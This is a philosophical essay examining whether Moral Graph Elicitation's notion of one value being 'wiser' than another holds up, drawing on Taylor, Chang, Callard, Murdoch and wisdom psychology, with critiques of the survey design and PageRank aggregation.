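The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that even the modest conclusion follows. *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (Levy, 2000) divides Taylor's case into two arguments. One, which Levy calls the argument from the human condition, appears to be the appeal to things that all people implicitly recognise, such as the link between understanding something and being able to use it. Levy accepts that this argument may work in the case Taylor chose but denies that it generalises. Taylor partly agrees, saying that such constants are much harder to establish in morality than in science and may be of no use in many cases.

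Levy thinks the transition argument does even worse, because all its evidence is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to some outlook. A relativist would reply to Taylor that people who have moved from X to Y judge the move by the standards of Y, so they naturally approve of it. They can also tell a story in which their earlier selves were confused, because they get their idea of confusion from Y. If they had moved from Y to X, they would have told a different story. The pianist and the astronomer are a small example of this.

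Levy adds that even if Taylor's arguments worked, someone could still reject the vindicated practice without being irrational. Taylor discusses Berber tribesmen for whom a family's honour can require the killing of a kinswoman. One of them might follow an argument for the equal worth of every human being, see its force, and still think that honour matters more. Taylor would say that the man can no longer dismiss the argument as irrelevant, but the man can accept that it counts without having to let it override honour.

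The best reply to the charge of relativism is to point to cases where people already held, before they changed, the standard by which the change was a gain. Joe had wanted all along to know whether he loved Anne, so he did not need a new outlook to see that he had been confused. Pete would have rejected the principle about eldest children even while he was acting on it. A relativist who says that these people gained nothing has to hold that confusion about one's own mind is no worse than clarity, and few people could believe this about themselves. If the relativist says that they gained something relative to commitments they already had, Taylor can agree, because the ad hominem model was meant to work that way. He never claimed to have refuted relativism in general. He says that some differences between cultures may be beyond argument, and gives Aztec human sacrifice as an example of a practice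 we barely understand. In his view, people have to find out whether argument can settle a difference by trying it in each case.

Some philosophers read Taylor as claiming more. Gracia Calandín, in *Charles Taylor*, presents the transition arguments as part of a "hermeneutical realism" and ends with a criticism of moral relativism. Lowney, in *Robust Moral Realism*, describes a later book in which Taylor and Hubert Dreyfus defend a robust realism about a world open to moral as well as scientific exploration. If there is such a world, Joe and Pete may have come to see part of it more accurately. But Levy seems to be right that their changes of mind don't show that it exists, since they would have had the same experiences without it.

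He also seems right about irrationality, though it matters less here. Taylor does say that the facts eventually forced people to see the move to modern science as a gain. About moral changes he usually makes a weaker claim, for instance that opponents of women's rights found their position harder and harder to defend. A person may even agree that a change is a gain in understanding and still refuse it because of what she would lose. That is a choice about how to live, and it need not rest on a mistake.

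The argument therefore only supports a claim about particular people. If someone disowns her old view once she sees what it rested on, moving to the new one is a gain for her, and we can judge this without a complete moral theory. It doesn't follow that Y is wiser than X for everyone who holds X.

### What the survey question keeps

The question of whether the person in a story became wiser keeps several parts of Taylor's account. It compares only two values at a time, and it is about the change from one to the other. The prompts that produce the stories also include a question about what has become clearer about the old value, which is close to asking which confusion the narrator removed.

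But a "yes" does not show whether the voter accepted this reason. One participant may think that the astronomer had mistaken exhaustion for virtue, while another may simply be glad that the astronomer has a hobby. Taylor justifies a transition entirely by the kind of change it was, so only the first participant has judged it as he would. A follow-up question, such as what the narrator had been wrong about before, would easily distinguish the two. If most voters could not name an error, the arrow would have little to do with epistemic gain.

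The larger difference is that Taylor addresses his argument to the person who holds X, while the survey's judges are onlookers with values of their own. Taylor's argument succeeds if it makes the person who holds X notice something she can't deny, and she can raise objections that the arguer then has to meet. Among the survey's judges, some hold X, some already hold Y, and others hold neither, and all their votes count equally toward an edge.

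Suppose that eleven of fifteen voters say the astronomer became wiser. Suppose also that in their interviews, six of the fifteen had described something like "Inspiring Discipline", five "Igniting Curiosity", and four other values. The eleven votes might come from all five who already favoured curiosity, all four who described other values, and two of the six who favoured discipline. The edge passes easily, yet four of the six who favoured discipline, the people to whom Taylor's argument is addressed, were not persuaded. The five who already favoured curiosity approved of a move towards their own view, as Levy's relativist would expect. If instead all six who favoured discipline had voted "wiser", along with five of the rest, the total would be the same and the edge would be much closer to what Taylor meant.

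The institute could check this by recounting its trial's votes on each edge, using only voters whose own card matched the value the narrator gave up. An average edge had at most about fifteen votes, so this would often leave three or four people, too few for a majority to mean much. A new trial would have to choose voters for this purpose. Even then, the survey would only measure how many of them found the story convincing on first reading, whereas Taylor's Pete had gone on to live differently before anyone called the change growth.

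## Wiser as a better balance: Ruth Chang on more comprehensive values

In Taylor's example, Joe became wiser by clearing up a confusion about love. The man who tells a friend exactly what is wrong with her novel may not be confused. He knows what honesty is, but he gives no weight to how she will take the criticism. The definition of "wiser" also covers cases like his, because a new value can be wiser by balancing the old one with others that matter. Klingefjord and colleagues take this idea from Ruth Chang, who was working on the different question of how people can correctly weigh very different things against each other.

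### What sets the weights

In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) starts from ordinary judgments. Someone choosing a career thinks deep-sea diving is more exciting and selling car insurance is more secure, and concludes that diving is better all things considered. At lunch, the grilled cheese is cheapest, the broccoli is healthiest and the steak tastes best, and a diner may judge the broccoli best overall. Chang assumes that some of these judgments are correct, and that they aren't just statements of what the person wants most. If so, something must determine how much health counts against cost and taste.

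Her answer begins with a case where that something is easy to name. A philosophy department has one place left for a graduate student. Alyssa has flair and originality but is somewhat unclear, while Bertrand is slightly clearer but shows little flair. Alyssa is the better candidate because she has more philosophical promise. Flair, originality and clarity are all parts of philosophical promise, and a lot of originality adds more to it than a little clarity does. Chang calls a value that has other values as parts "more comprehensive".

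She then argues that harder-looking cases work the same way. On the day American taxes are due, you can do your taxes or walk in the park. Suppose doing your taxes is better, given the fine you would avoid, your duty to your country and the pleasant afternoon you would miss. No word covers all three, but Chang thinks a more comprehensive value without a name sets their weights. Her companion paper, *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, adds the case of a marathon runner who is leading in the last mile when she sees a stranger drowning. She should obviously stop. Chang asks why this choice should need a different kind of explanation from the choice of Alyssa, since it is just as clear.

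One rival explanation is that values simply have weights, as physical forces have strengths. Gravity and electromagnetism interact without a third force to combine them. Chang replies that the weights change with the circumstances. For example, if Dee is a first-rate philosopher and a mediocre teacher, and Ee is roughly the reverse, a research university would be right to prefer Dee, but a teaching college should give more weight to Ee's teaching.

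Chang argues that adding the circumstances is still not enough. Suppose that only you can save a child in Bangkok, and that going would require a great sacrifice. Normally a greater sacrifice weakens your duty to go. But if what matters is heroism, a greater sacrifice makes going count for more. The child and the sacrifice are the same in both cases, so something else must determine which way the sacrifice counts.

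Chang's best argument seems to be her reply to the suggestion that a principle or a purpose sets the weights. If a principle is only a list of weights, then people who accept it have already agreed on the weights. Yet the members of a hiring committee can all want the best philosopher and still argue about how much originality counts against knowledge of history. They seem to be arguing about what philosophical talent is. Chang compares a value to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where each piece goes. She admits that this is a metaphor and that she can't say what gives a value its unity.

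### Is the comprehensive value only a label?

A sceptic will suspect that people reach a verdict first and then invent a value to fit it. If every correct judgment can have its own nameless value, appealing to that value does not explain why the runner should stop.

Chang answers that the lack of a name proves little. She imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing their bosses. They agree that demanding sex from a woman in exchange for her job is worse than treating predatory behaviour as a joke, but disagree about whether pinups are worse than pats on the head. They would deny that a single idea united these complaints, because nobody had yet coined the term "sexual harassment".

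She also offers a test of whether a more comprehensive value is genuine, which is that a person can be mistaken about the weights of its components. If you had to choose the best of a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, given the usefulness of the first, the beauty of the second and the taste of the third, you wouldn't know where to begin. You could declare that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but you would have made that rule up, and nobody could show that the number was wrong.

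The test is useful, but it doesn't rule out every rival. The philosopher James Okapal is sympathetic to W. D. Ross's view, on which a person recognises the principles that bear on a case and then balances them by judgment. Such a judgment could also be mistaken, even with no further value behind it. Okapal thinks Chang sometimes assumes what she has to prove. For example, she says that even God could not weigh one candidate's philosophical talent against another's teaching without knowing the circumstances, because there is no fact to know. Anyone who thinks values have fixed weights would deny that. In *All Things Considered*, Chang says she aims only to show that her view deserves to be taken seriously.

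Moral Graph Elicitation can still work if Okapal is right, since people can learn to balance things well whatever makes a balance correct. But the method needs values that people can choose by and put on a card, whereas Chang allows that someone may reach the right verdict without thinking of the comprehensive value or being able to describe it. It also needs a way to rank values themselves, while Chang uses values to rank lunches and job candidates. Someone who looks for philosophical promise will usually choose better than someone who looks only for clarity, so it makes sense to call the first person wiser. But a value with more parts is not automatically wiser, because the weights also have to be right. A person who considers flair, originality and clarity, but gives clarity nearly all the weight, will still admit Bertrand.

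### A friend's poor manuscript

Suppose the frank man's friend gives him another novel, and it is poor. If he ranks honesty above tact, he lists every fault, whatever her situation. If he compromises, he gently mentions half the faults, which may leave her hurt and misinformed.

Someone with a better balance would first want to know why she is showing him the book. If it is an early draft that she is enjoying, he might mention only the problem she can fix next. If she is about to give up her job to promote it, he should tell her plainly that it isn't ready, even if this spoils the evening. Honesty counts for nearly everything in the second case and for less in the first, so the right balance between the two values depends on the situation and isn't always halfway.

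The value that includes both might be friendship, or a particular way of being a friend to someone who writes. It seems to pass Chang's test. Another friend who praised every page while she spent her savings would be making a mistake about friendship, not merely preferring different weights. If the man were reading the book for a publisher, the same faults and the same hurt feelings would count differently, because his job would be to judge the book.

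He can also fool himself. He has learned to ask which true things she can use at this stage, and he may decide every time that she can't use bad news yet. Then he has only exchanged honesty for tact. To tell whether he has, we would need to know if he ever says the painful thing, and a short transition story that ends with a grateful friend would not show this. Participants could judge a balancing value much better if the story showed it leading the narrator to be kind on one occasion and requiring him to hurt someone on another.

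It would be a shift in focus if he instead decided that what matters is having fun together, stopped reading her work, and went hiking with her. Both may be happier, but having fun gives him no way to decide between honesty and tact when she hands him the next manuscript. In a wisdom upgrade, the new value still includes what he cared about in the old one. He no longer needs frankness as a separate value, because telling the truth has become part of how he is a friend.

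### Curiosity and a healthy family

Participants in the 2023 trial agreed that neither "igniting curiosity" nor "fostering a healthy family environment" was the better value. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both are important in their own way, and that no obvious balancing value shows when each applies. They call the move from curiosity to family life a shift in focus.

The result seems right, but the explanation confuses whether one value includes the other with whether a third value includes both. There is no arrow between the cards for curiosity and family life because neither value includes the other. If a participant had written a card for a third value that includes both, that card could have had arrows from each of them, and there would still have been no arrow between the two. Nobody in the trial had the job of looking for such a card.

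Chang's argument gives some reason to think that a third value exists, because parents can easily judge between these two in some cases. If the boy is ten minutes from finishing a game he has programmed himself, dinner can wait. If he has missed dinner every night for a month, including the night his grandmother came, he should stop and eat with the family. A balancing value might also show how to do both at once, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out in a note. The boy's father could learn to program with him, which would serve the boy's curiosity and bring them together. "Being a good parent" would cover all this, but it is too general for a card, and someone would still have to list what a parent should look for.

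### Incommensurable, or on a par?

One could also reply that curiosity and family life are incommensurable, so nobody could balance them. Chang notes in her *Introduction* to a volume on the subject that philosophers disagree about what this word means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some use it when no common unit measures two things, and others only when the two can't even be ranked. The lack of a unit is harmless here, because the parents know when dinner can wait without measuring curiosity in any unit.

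An inability to rank would be more serious. Chang argued in her Oxford thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), that options are never incomparable in this way. In her 2004 papers, she allows that some considerations don't combine at all, such as how neatly one person drinks a glass of milk and how elegantly another turns the pages of a book. Even an extreme difference doesn't help, because sloppy drinking is not worse than elegant page-turning in any respect that makes sense. Extreme cases involving curiosity and family life are easy to rank, so these two values are probably not a pair of this kind.

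Many evenings are not extreme, though, and a parent may think hard and find neither choice better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses such cases by asking whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Some philosophers say that one of them was, or that they were exactly equal, and that we can't tell. Others say that the two are incomparable, or that "more creative" is too vague to give an answer. Chang argues for a further possibility, that they are "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

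A common test for whether two things are equal is to improve one slightly and see if it becomes better than the other. If Mozart and a great sculptor were exactly equal, one more fine sonata would put Mozart ahead, but it doesn't seem to. Yet we can easily compare Mozart with a mediocre sculptor, so it would be strange if we couldn't compare him with a great one.

A participant who thinks two values are on a par has made up her mind, and more information may not change it. The survey gives her no good way to report this. The word "parallel" in the fourth answer, "unrelated or parallel", comes close to her view, but people who think the two values have nothing to do with each other would choose the same answer. When that answer isn't offered, she has to choose "no" or claim a doubt she doesn't have.

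| What the participant thinks | Likely answer, if there are four | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| One value is wiser, but she can't tell which | Not sure | More detail or more time |
| The values are exactly equal | Parallel | A slight improvement to either card |
| The values are on a par | Parallel, or not sure | A large improvement to either card |
| No comparison makes sense | Unrelated | Nothing |

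Researchers could use the last column as a test. They could add one good item to the curiosity card, show the new version to a separate group, and see whether more people chose it. They could also give some participants a longer story and see whether the "not sure" answers became less common. Fifteen votes would be far too few. They would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points.

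### What a blank leaves out

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the graph will have gaps where people's values conflict and no further value balances them. They say such a graph would be pluralistic and leave the model some discretion. Leaving discretion is a good policy when two values are on a par. The model could tell the parent that both matter and help him think about this particular evening.

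It is a worse policy for the other pairs without an edge. If most voters were unsure, the organisers should ask more people or write a clearer story. If voters split over which value was wiser, the model should probably be careful about taking a side. If GPT-4 never proposed the pair, the missing edge gives no information about the values. A developer who sees only the edges can't tell these cases apart, but the organisers could easily fix this by publishing the count of each answer for every pair.

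The gaps also disappear once PageRank turns the graph into a ranking. In the invented PageRank example, curiosity ranked above a calm home, although no arrow connected them, because more cards had arrows to it. Both proposed training methods use this order, so the model would learn to favour curiosity over a calm home even if every participant who compared them thought that neither was wiser.

Assigning values to different contexts only partly avoids this problem. If curiosity belongs to "When motivation is an issue" and family life to a context about conflict at home, the two are never ranked against each other. But if a boy won't do his homework and his parents are quarrelling about it, both contexts apply at once. The model has a winning value for each context, but nobody has judged how to weigh the two.

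## Telling moral progress from mere change, from the inside

People who change their values usually think they have improved, partly because they judge the change by the values they now hold. Someone who leaves a law firm to run a farm and someone who does the reverse will probably both say they have learned what matters. Clarifying an old value, or balancing it with others, would be a real improvement. But a person can sincerely say she has done either and be wrong, so it helps to know which signs would justify her in thinking she has made progress.

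The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described a change that most readers count as progress. A mother thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished and tiresomely childish. She behaves perfectly towards the wife, so nobody knows what she thinks. But she suspects she is being snobbish and jealous, makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple.

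Three other people seem to have changed for the worse. A lonely student joins a cult, gives it his savings and feels at peace. A lawyer who began by defending tenants loses case after case for ten years and decides that everyone is out for themselves. A girl whose family won't send her to school stops wanting to go. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has shrunk to fit what the person can get.

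### Signs that the person can report

The simplest sign of moral progress is that the person endorses the change afterwards, but this rules out only some changes. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard recalls Harry Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts, one who rejects his craving and one who approves of it. The first hasn't improved by coming to want the drug, and he would say so himself. But the second endorses his craving, and the cult convert probably endorses his conversion more warmly than the mother-in-law endorses her second look.

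Callard argues that people can't give themselves a new value just by approving of it. If I ask whether one of my values is worth having, I already hold it, so it will count in its own favour. If I set it aside and ask whether someone with only my other values should adopt it, the answer is about that imaginary person and not about me. For the same reason, approving of a value I have already acquired does little to vindicate it.

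The definition of "wiser" relies on a stronger sign, that the person no longer needs to choose by the old value. This fits the mother-in-law, who used to watch for lapses of dignity and no longer needs to once she sees the warmth in the same behaviour.

But the lawyer no longer needs her old value either. She used to ask whether a settlement was fair to the tenant. Now she asks what each side can get away with, which settles every case with much less anguish. Klingefjord and colleagues also require a reason for the change, such as that the new value clarified the old one. The lawyer says that her concern for justice was really a wish to feel important, which she now pursues more directly. The girl can likewise say that what she really wanted from school was respect, which she earns by running the household well. GPT-4 could turn either account into a convincing transition story.

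In both cases, the old value seems to have become too painful to hold, and the person then reinterpreted it as something she could satisfy. These clarifications are probably false, because the lawyer did care about tenants. But then the definition depends heavily on the word "really", and she needs some other way to find out what her old value was really about.

The sign also misses some real improvements. Suppose a devoted father begins to care about the strangers downstream of the factory he manages. He needs his devotion as much as before, and some evenings he now has to choose between his children and a safety inspection. Neither value is wiser than the other, but he has become wiser. If he later finds a value that balances the two, a moral graph could record that step, but it would have no arrow for the earlier step, when he noticed something he had ignored for years.

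A more demanding sign is that the person can explain why the old view appealed to her and where it went wrong, as MacIntyre requires. The mother-in-law can do this by pointing to her jealousy, which would make an ordinary young woman look vulgar. But Stanley Cavell complained that nothing in Murdoch's example shows the mother-in-law coming to see herself differently. If he is right, she has a better opinion of her daughter-in-law but no account of her own mistake, and it would be reasonable to trust the change a little less.

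But the convert has a more complete explanation than she does. His teachers have told him that outsiders cling to family and career out of fear, and that doubt is a symptom of the same fear. This explains both the appeal and the error of his old life, but it would explain any other life equally well. The lawyer's theory that idealists are vain has the same fault. A useful explanation has to fit the particular person, and she has to be able to check it. The mother-in-law could ask herself whether she also disliked her son's earlier girlfriends. If she liked them all, jealousy is probably the wrong explanation.

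### Convincing an earlier self

A person might avoid judging her new values only by those same values if she could defend the change to her earlier self. The mother-in-law could, because she already wanted to be fair, but the lawyer could not. The lawyer's younger self would be appalled and, after hearing about the ten years of lost cases, might say that somebody ought to change the law. This is the only sign discussed so far that counts against the lawyer.

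It is less useful against the cult, because the recruiter won the student over by appealing to things he already cared about. The student was lonely and wanted to be useful, and the recruiter offered him company and a purpose. We could insist on an honest defence that mentions the savings and the friends the student would stop seeing. He might well have refused if he had heard it.

A more serious problem is that an earlier self may be unable to appreciate a real improvement. Callard uses "aspiration" for the work of acquiring a value one does not yet grasp. Her main example is a music class with two students, whom Katsafanas (2019) names Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she also wants to love music for its own sake, and she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her do so. She can't yet explain what is good about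 music, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. If she succeeds, she won't be able to explain exactly what she has gained to her earlier self, who can't yet hear it.

Callard develops the problem from a dilemma in the philosopher Galen Strawson's work. If Jane's love of music follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what she was committed to all along. If it doesn't follow from them, it is hard to see how acquiring it was her own doing. In Callard's account of aspiration, the later self sets the standard, rather than the earlier self as in most accounts of self-improvement. The earlier self tries to find her way to that standard with a partial but improving understanding of it.

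Jane can act rationally in the meantime because she has what Callard calls a proleptic (anticipatory) reason. Part of it, such as the grade, appeals to her now, and she will fully understand the rest only later. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard concludes that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying the values one already has.

If this is right, requiring a defence that convinces the earlier self is too strict, because Jane's love of music would count as mere change. But letting the later self decide is risky, because the convert will also say that his old self could not have understood and was feeling his way towards the person he is now. Callard explains how someone can rationally work towards an unfamiliar value, but whether the value is worth the work is a separate question.

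Katsafanas doubts that Jane's situation is so unusual. He used to detest long-distance running but wanted to enjoy it, and eventually he did. He thinks ordinary reasons explain this. He already liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and a challenge, and running became easier with practice. He also thinks that Jane knows more than Callard allows. She can say that music seems valuable to her, even if she can't say why, and she can point to people she respects who love it. He observes that all of Callard's aspirants have people like this to learn from.

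His observation suggests a weaker and better version of the sign. The later self doesn't need to explain the whole value, but she should be able to point to something the earlier self had good reason to trust. Jane can name a teacher whose judgment had proved sound on other matters. The convert had models too, but he met them all inside the cult, while the friends whose judgment he used to trust were alarmed.

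### New information and outside pressure

Besides what the person says or could say, we can look at what she does when her circumstances change. Suppose a free school opens near the girl's home and her father relents. If she goes the next morning, she had never stopped valuing education, and she was content without it only because she couldn't have it. If she attends for a term and then decides that she prefers running the household, her choice deserves much more respect.

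The lawyer's cynicism, on the other hand, survives any evidence. When a colleague represents a tenant for free, she assumes he wants the publicity. When he avoids publicity, she assumes he wants to feel superior. Her view has outlasted ten years of new facts, but that doesn't make it well supported, because she would have let none of them count against it. The convert's beliefs survive because he has agreed not to speak to former members, who could tell him the reverse of his story. Taylor's asymmetry argument would require him to consider that reverse story.

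Murdoch removes this test from her own example by supposing that the couple have moved abroad, or that the young woman has died, so that the whole change happens in the mother-in-law's mind. She admits that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself, and replies that she has in mind a case where the motive was love or justice. Murdoch can stipulate this because she invented the case, but the mother-in-law can't, and a kind delusion about a daughter-in-law she will never see again might feel to her exactly like justice.

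Moral progress usually leaves more time for correction than mere change does. Thomason's review of Callard's *Aspiration* describes people who decide to become parents. They imagine parenthood, spend time with other people's children and try to learn what it would be like, with many fits and starts. Each step gives them new information and a chance to turn back. A change made over several years, with chances to abandon it, is more trustworthy than one made at a weekend retreat where participants don't have their phones.

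The retreat also suggests the last sign, that pressure did not produce the change. This gives the right answer for the convert, whose teachers kept him tired and away from his friends, and for the girl, who had no choice. But pressure also starts many good changes. Suppose a law forces a workshop owner to hire women, and he resents it. Ten years later he is glad and would keep hiring them if the law were repealed. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, argues that changes in people's economic and social conditions, and in what they are able to know, are the main driver of moral progress. If she is right, accepting only changes that began in free reflection would mean rejecting much of the moral progress in history.

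The lawyer shows that the sign can also fail in the other direction, since nobody forced her to become a cynic. Counting her ten years of defeat as pressure would make most hard experience pressure, and few people become wise without hard experience. It seems better to ask whether the change would last once the pressure stopped, and whether the person did some of the work herself. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers help people acquire values but usually can't do it without the learner's participation.

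| Sign | Mother-in-law | Music student | Cult convert | Cynical lawyer | Girl kept from school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No longer needs the old value | Yes | No, she added one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the old view's appeal and error | Yes | Partly | Yes, too easily | Yes, too easily | Yes |
| Could defend it to her or his earlier self | Yes | Partly | Only by hiding the costs | No | Probably not |
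| Survives new information | Unknown | Probably | Only by avoiding it | Yes, whatever happens | No |
| Would last without pressure | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |

Endorsement doesn't separate the cases at all. The next two signs are nearly as unhelpful, because the only "no" among them is for the music student, who did improve. Yet these are the signs a short transition story usually contains. The astronomer in the 2023 trial endorses her change, no longer needs discipline, and says discipline had left her exhausted. The last three signs are more useful, but to apply them we need to know how the change came about and what happened afterwards.

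### What counts as moral progress

Murdoch's case fits one philosophical account of progress well. In her 1961 essay "Against Dryness", quoted in the blog post *we have suffered* (2014), she wrote that moral progress takes place through "an enriching and deepening of concepts". The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams developed a similar idea in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999). She holds that progress in belief means a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have, and that progress in practice means realising this understanding in behaviour and institutions.

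On this account, progress is always local. We can say that the world has become freer or more equal relative to some conception of freedom or equality, but not that it has become better without qualification (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019).

This gives another way to judge the lawyer. She used to notice whether a tenant understood the lease, whether the landlord had acted in good faith, and whether a compromise would last, but now she notices who has leverage. Her concept of justice has become poorer, though she thinks she sees more clearly. The convert's concepts have become poorer too, because he now sorts everyone he meets into members and outsiders.

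But a person can deepen their understanding of a concept that deserves less of their attention. A man might refine his idea of family honour until he takes every glance at his sister as an insult. He understands honour more richly than his father did, and is worse for it. So to judge whether deepening a concept is progress, we seem to need to judge whether the concept is a good one. Moody-Adams could reply that the man has a poor grasp of respect, but this helps only if respect is the concept that ought to matter here.

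Some progress also seems to need new concepts. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by Matthew Congdon lists "genocide", "racism", "hate speech" and "sexual harassment" as fairly recent concepts that have become matters of settled moral fact. It also raises the question of whether such facts were waiting to be discovered. Perhaps they were, since the complaints of Chang's two secretaries in 1950 belonged together before anyone had a name for them. Someone who shares Moody-Adams's view could say that "sexual harassment" deepened an older concept of unfair treatment, but that makes it harder to think of any new concept that would count against her.

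Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell start from clear examples of moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and sort them into types instead of choosing one formula for progress. They are wary of starting from a finished moral theory because people have often been wrong about morality, and the causes of their errors may persist. Their types include better concepts, a better understanding of who deserves moral consideration, better motives, better compliance with valid norms, and the removal of moral blame from things that never deserved it.

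Several of these types would not show up in a moral graph. A teacher who has long believed in igniting curiosity and finally starts to practise it has improved, but her values card stays the same. A grandmother who used to think it her duty to stop children from writing with their left hands learns that there is nothing wrong with left-handed writing. She is better off without her old value, though she has neither clarified it nor balanced it with another. The definition of "wiser" gives clarifying and balancing only as examples, so it may cover her case. But every story describes a move from one value to another, and she has not replaced her old value with a new one.

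### What the method has to assume

Klingefjord and colleagues describe moral learning as a "locally-justified transition". Even without a complete moral theory behind it, this idea includes claims that someone could reject. The method seems to need at least these:

1. Some changes of value are improvements and not only changes.
2. People can judge an improvement locally, by comparing two values in one context, without a complete moral theory.
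3. Onlookers can make this judgment about someone else's change.

Almost every theory of morality accepts the first claim in some form. Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so an improvement brings a person closer to those facts. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned well, so an improvement brings a person closer to what they would accept in that case. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist, thinks that people make progress by solving problems in how they live together. He often describes this as progress *from* a difficulty, and people can recognise such progress without knowing where they should end up. Hermann also defends local progress without assuming moral realism. Relativists can accept that a change is an improvement relative to an outlook, though they deny that it is an improvement full stop. Only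 a thorough sceptic about morality has to reject the claim altogether.

It helps that a claim of moral progress is only comparative. *Vindicating moral progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that moral progress means things are better than they were, not that they are now good. Someone can call equal voting rights for women an improvement and still criticise every inequality that remains. Likewise, an arrow in a moral graph marks one value only as wiser than another in a given context.

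The second claim, that people can judge improvement locally, fits Kitcher's view well. If a family has quarrelled over a boy's homework every night for a year and now doesn't, its members can call this an improvement without a theory of the good life. They would also want to know that the quarrels stopped because they solved the problem, not because the boy gave up on being heard. Constructivists can also accept local comparisons if good reasoning supports the change. Relativists can accept them between people who share an outlook.

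Realists can accept the claim as a rule of thumb, but they should be more careful here, because they think a step can look like a gain to everyone involved and still lead away from the truth. The feudal lord who learned to feed his tenants may also have become more comfortable with being a lord. The lawyer's case gives everyone a reason for similar care, since her change looks like clarification until we compare her with her earlier self. Local judgment seems reliable enough when the judge knows how the change came about, but it is much more contestable when she knows only the two values and the narrator's opinion of them.

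The claim about onlookers is the most contestable. Realists can accept it in principle, because the moral facts are the same for everybody and an onlooker may have less reason to deceive herself. The convert's sister probably judges his conversion better than he does, because she has watched him lose weight and stop calling. Constructivists who think reason makes the same demands on everyone can also trust a thoughtful onlooker, but those who think reasons depend on each person's own commitments need her to reason from the narrator's commitments, not her own.

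Kitcher's version is more demanding in a different way, because he wants moral inquiry to include the people a change affects and to give them good information and a real hearing. Strangers who read a story about a father would not be enough for him, because the son is not among them. A relativist would say that an onlooker's vote only reflects how the change looks from the onlooker's outlook. The vote could still be useful if the voters and the model's users share an outlook, but it would show much less than the word "wiser" suggests.

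The woman in the 2023 trial who came to oppose abortion and saw that as growth shows how much a person and onlookers can disagree about whether a change is growth. Her card went into a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

Other participants widely endorsed it as wiser. She might have seen it as a step back towards the view she had outgrown. She had told the chatbot that she would accept her card only for fellow Christians, and that she could not encourage anyone to follow another religion. A realist could say that either she or those who endorsed it were mistaken. On a relativist's view, each judgment might be correct by its own standard, and an arrow would record only one of them.

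Klingefjord and colleagues have a possible answer, but their paper describes the key result in two ways. In one place, it reports that 89% of participants who had written a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This would strongly support the claim about onlookers, since it would mean that people the voters had overruled usually came to agree with them. Elsewhere, the 89% is only the share who called their value's position *fair*, and participants could think the position fair while still believing their own value was wiser.

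## Can ordinary people recognize wisdom?

Every arrow in a moral graph depends on onlookers' judgment of which value is wiser. Whether onlookers are good at recognising wisdom is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied versions of it since the 1960s. Testing people's judgment requires a standard other than their own opinion, and every standard psychologists have tried is open to dispute.

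### Wise reasoning

Psychologists who study wisdom often measure how a person reasons about a difficult problem, such as a family conflict. They check whether she admits the limits of what she knows (intellectual humility), considers how the situation looks to others, expects that the situation may change, and searches for a compromise. In a typical study, she talks through a conflict and trained raters score her answer for each of these habits. Other studies use questionnaires that ask people how they thought about a conflict of their own.

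A father who says that his son is lazy and needs firmness would score badly on this measure. Another father would score well if he said that he may have misread the boy, that homework might humiliate a child who reads slowly, that things could look different in a year, and that he and his son might agree on an hour of homework after dinner. Both fathers might be guided by the card "Inspiring Discipline", so researchers can't use the measure to tell which of two cards is wiser. They could use it to check whether people who call a narrator wiser are noticing a change in how the narrator thinks.

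The measure is based on a more formal definition of wisdom. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), a review led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, followed a meeting in Toronto where wisdom researchers tried to agree on a common model. It defines wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing", which roughly means thinking well about people and situations, with moral aims. According to *The Missing Links* (2020), a commentary on the review, the main components are balancing viewpoints, being humble about one's knowledge, adapting to context and using multiple perspectives.

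Specialists still disagree about the model. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, want it to include the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. In *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (2020), Grossmann and his co-authors had to clarify what morality means in their definition. Morality seems the hardest part to leave out. A skilled swindler would do well on a test of thinking habits alone, because he knows the limits of his information, considers his victim's point of view and adapts to circumstances. But if raters must also decide whether his aims are good, they need the moral judgment that the test was supposed to measure.

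Researchers also disagree about whether wisdom belongs to a person at all. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020), in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, argue that it varies with the situation, and that tests which ignore the situation produce biases and errors. They note that people tend to reason more wisely about social problems than about personal ones, despite knowing more about the personal ones. This somewhat supports asking onlookers, since a participant who judges the astronomer has nothing at stake.

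Few researchers, if any, seem to have asked untrained people and trained raters to judge the same answers for wise reasoning, so the evidence about lay judgment comes from research on related questions.

### Whom people see as wise

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, studied whom people regard as wise. They recruited 16 samples, ranging from college students to members of minority populations. Participants compared ten people, among them a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a religious person, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and themselves. They read a short description of everyone but themselves. The scientist, for example, was described as gathering information about plants, animals and people to make sense of the world.

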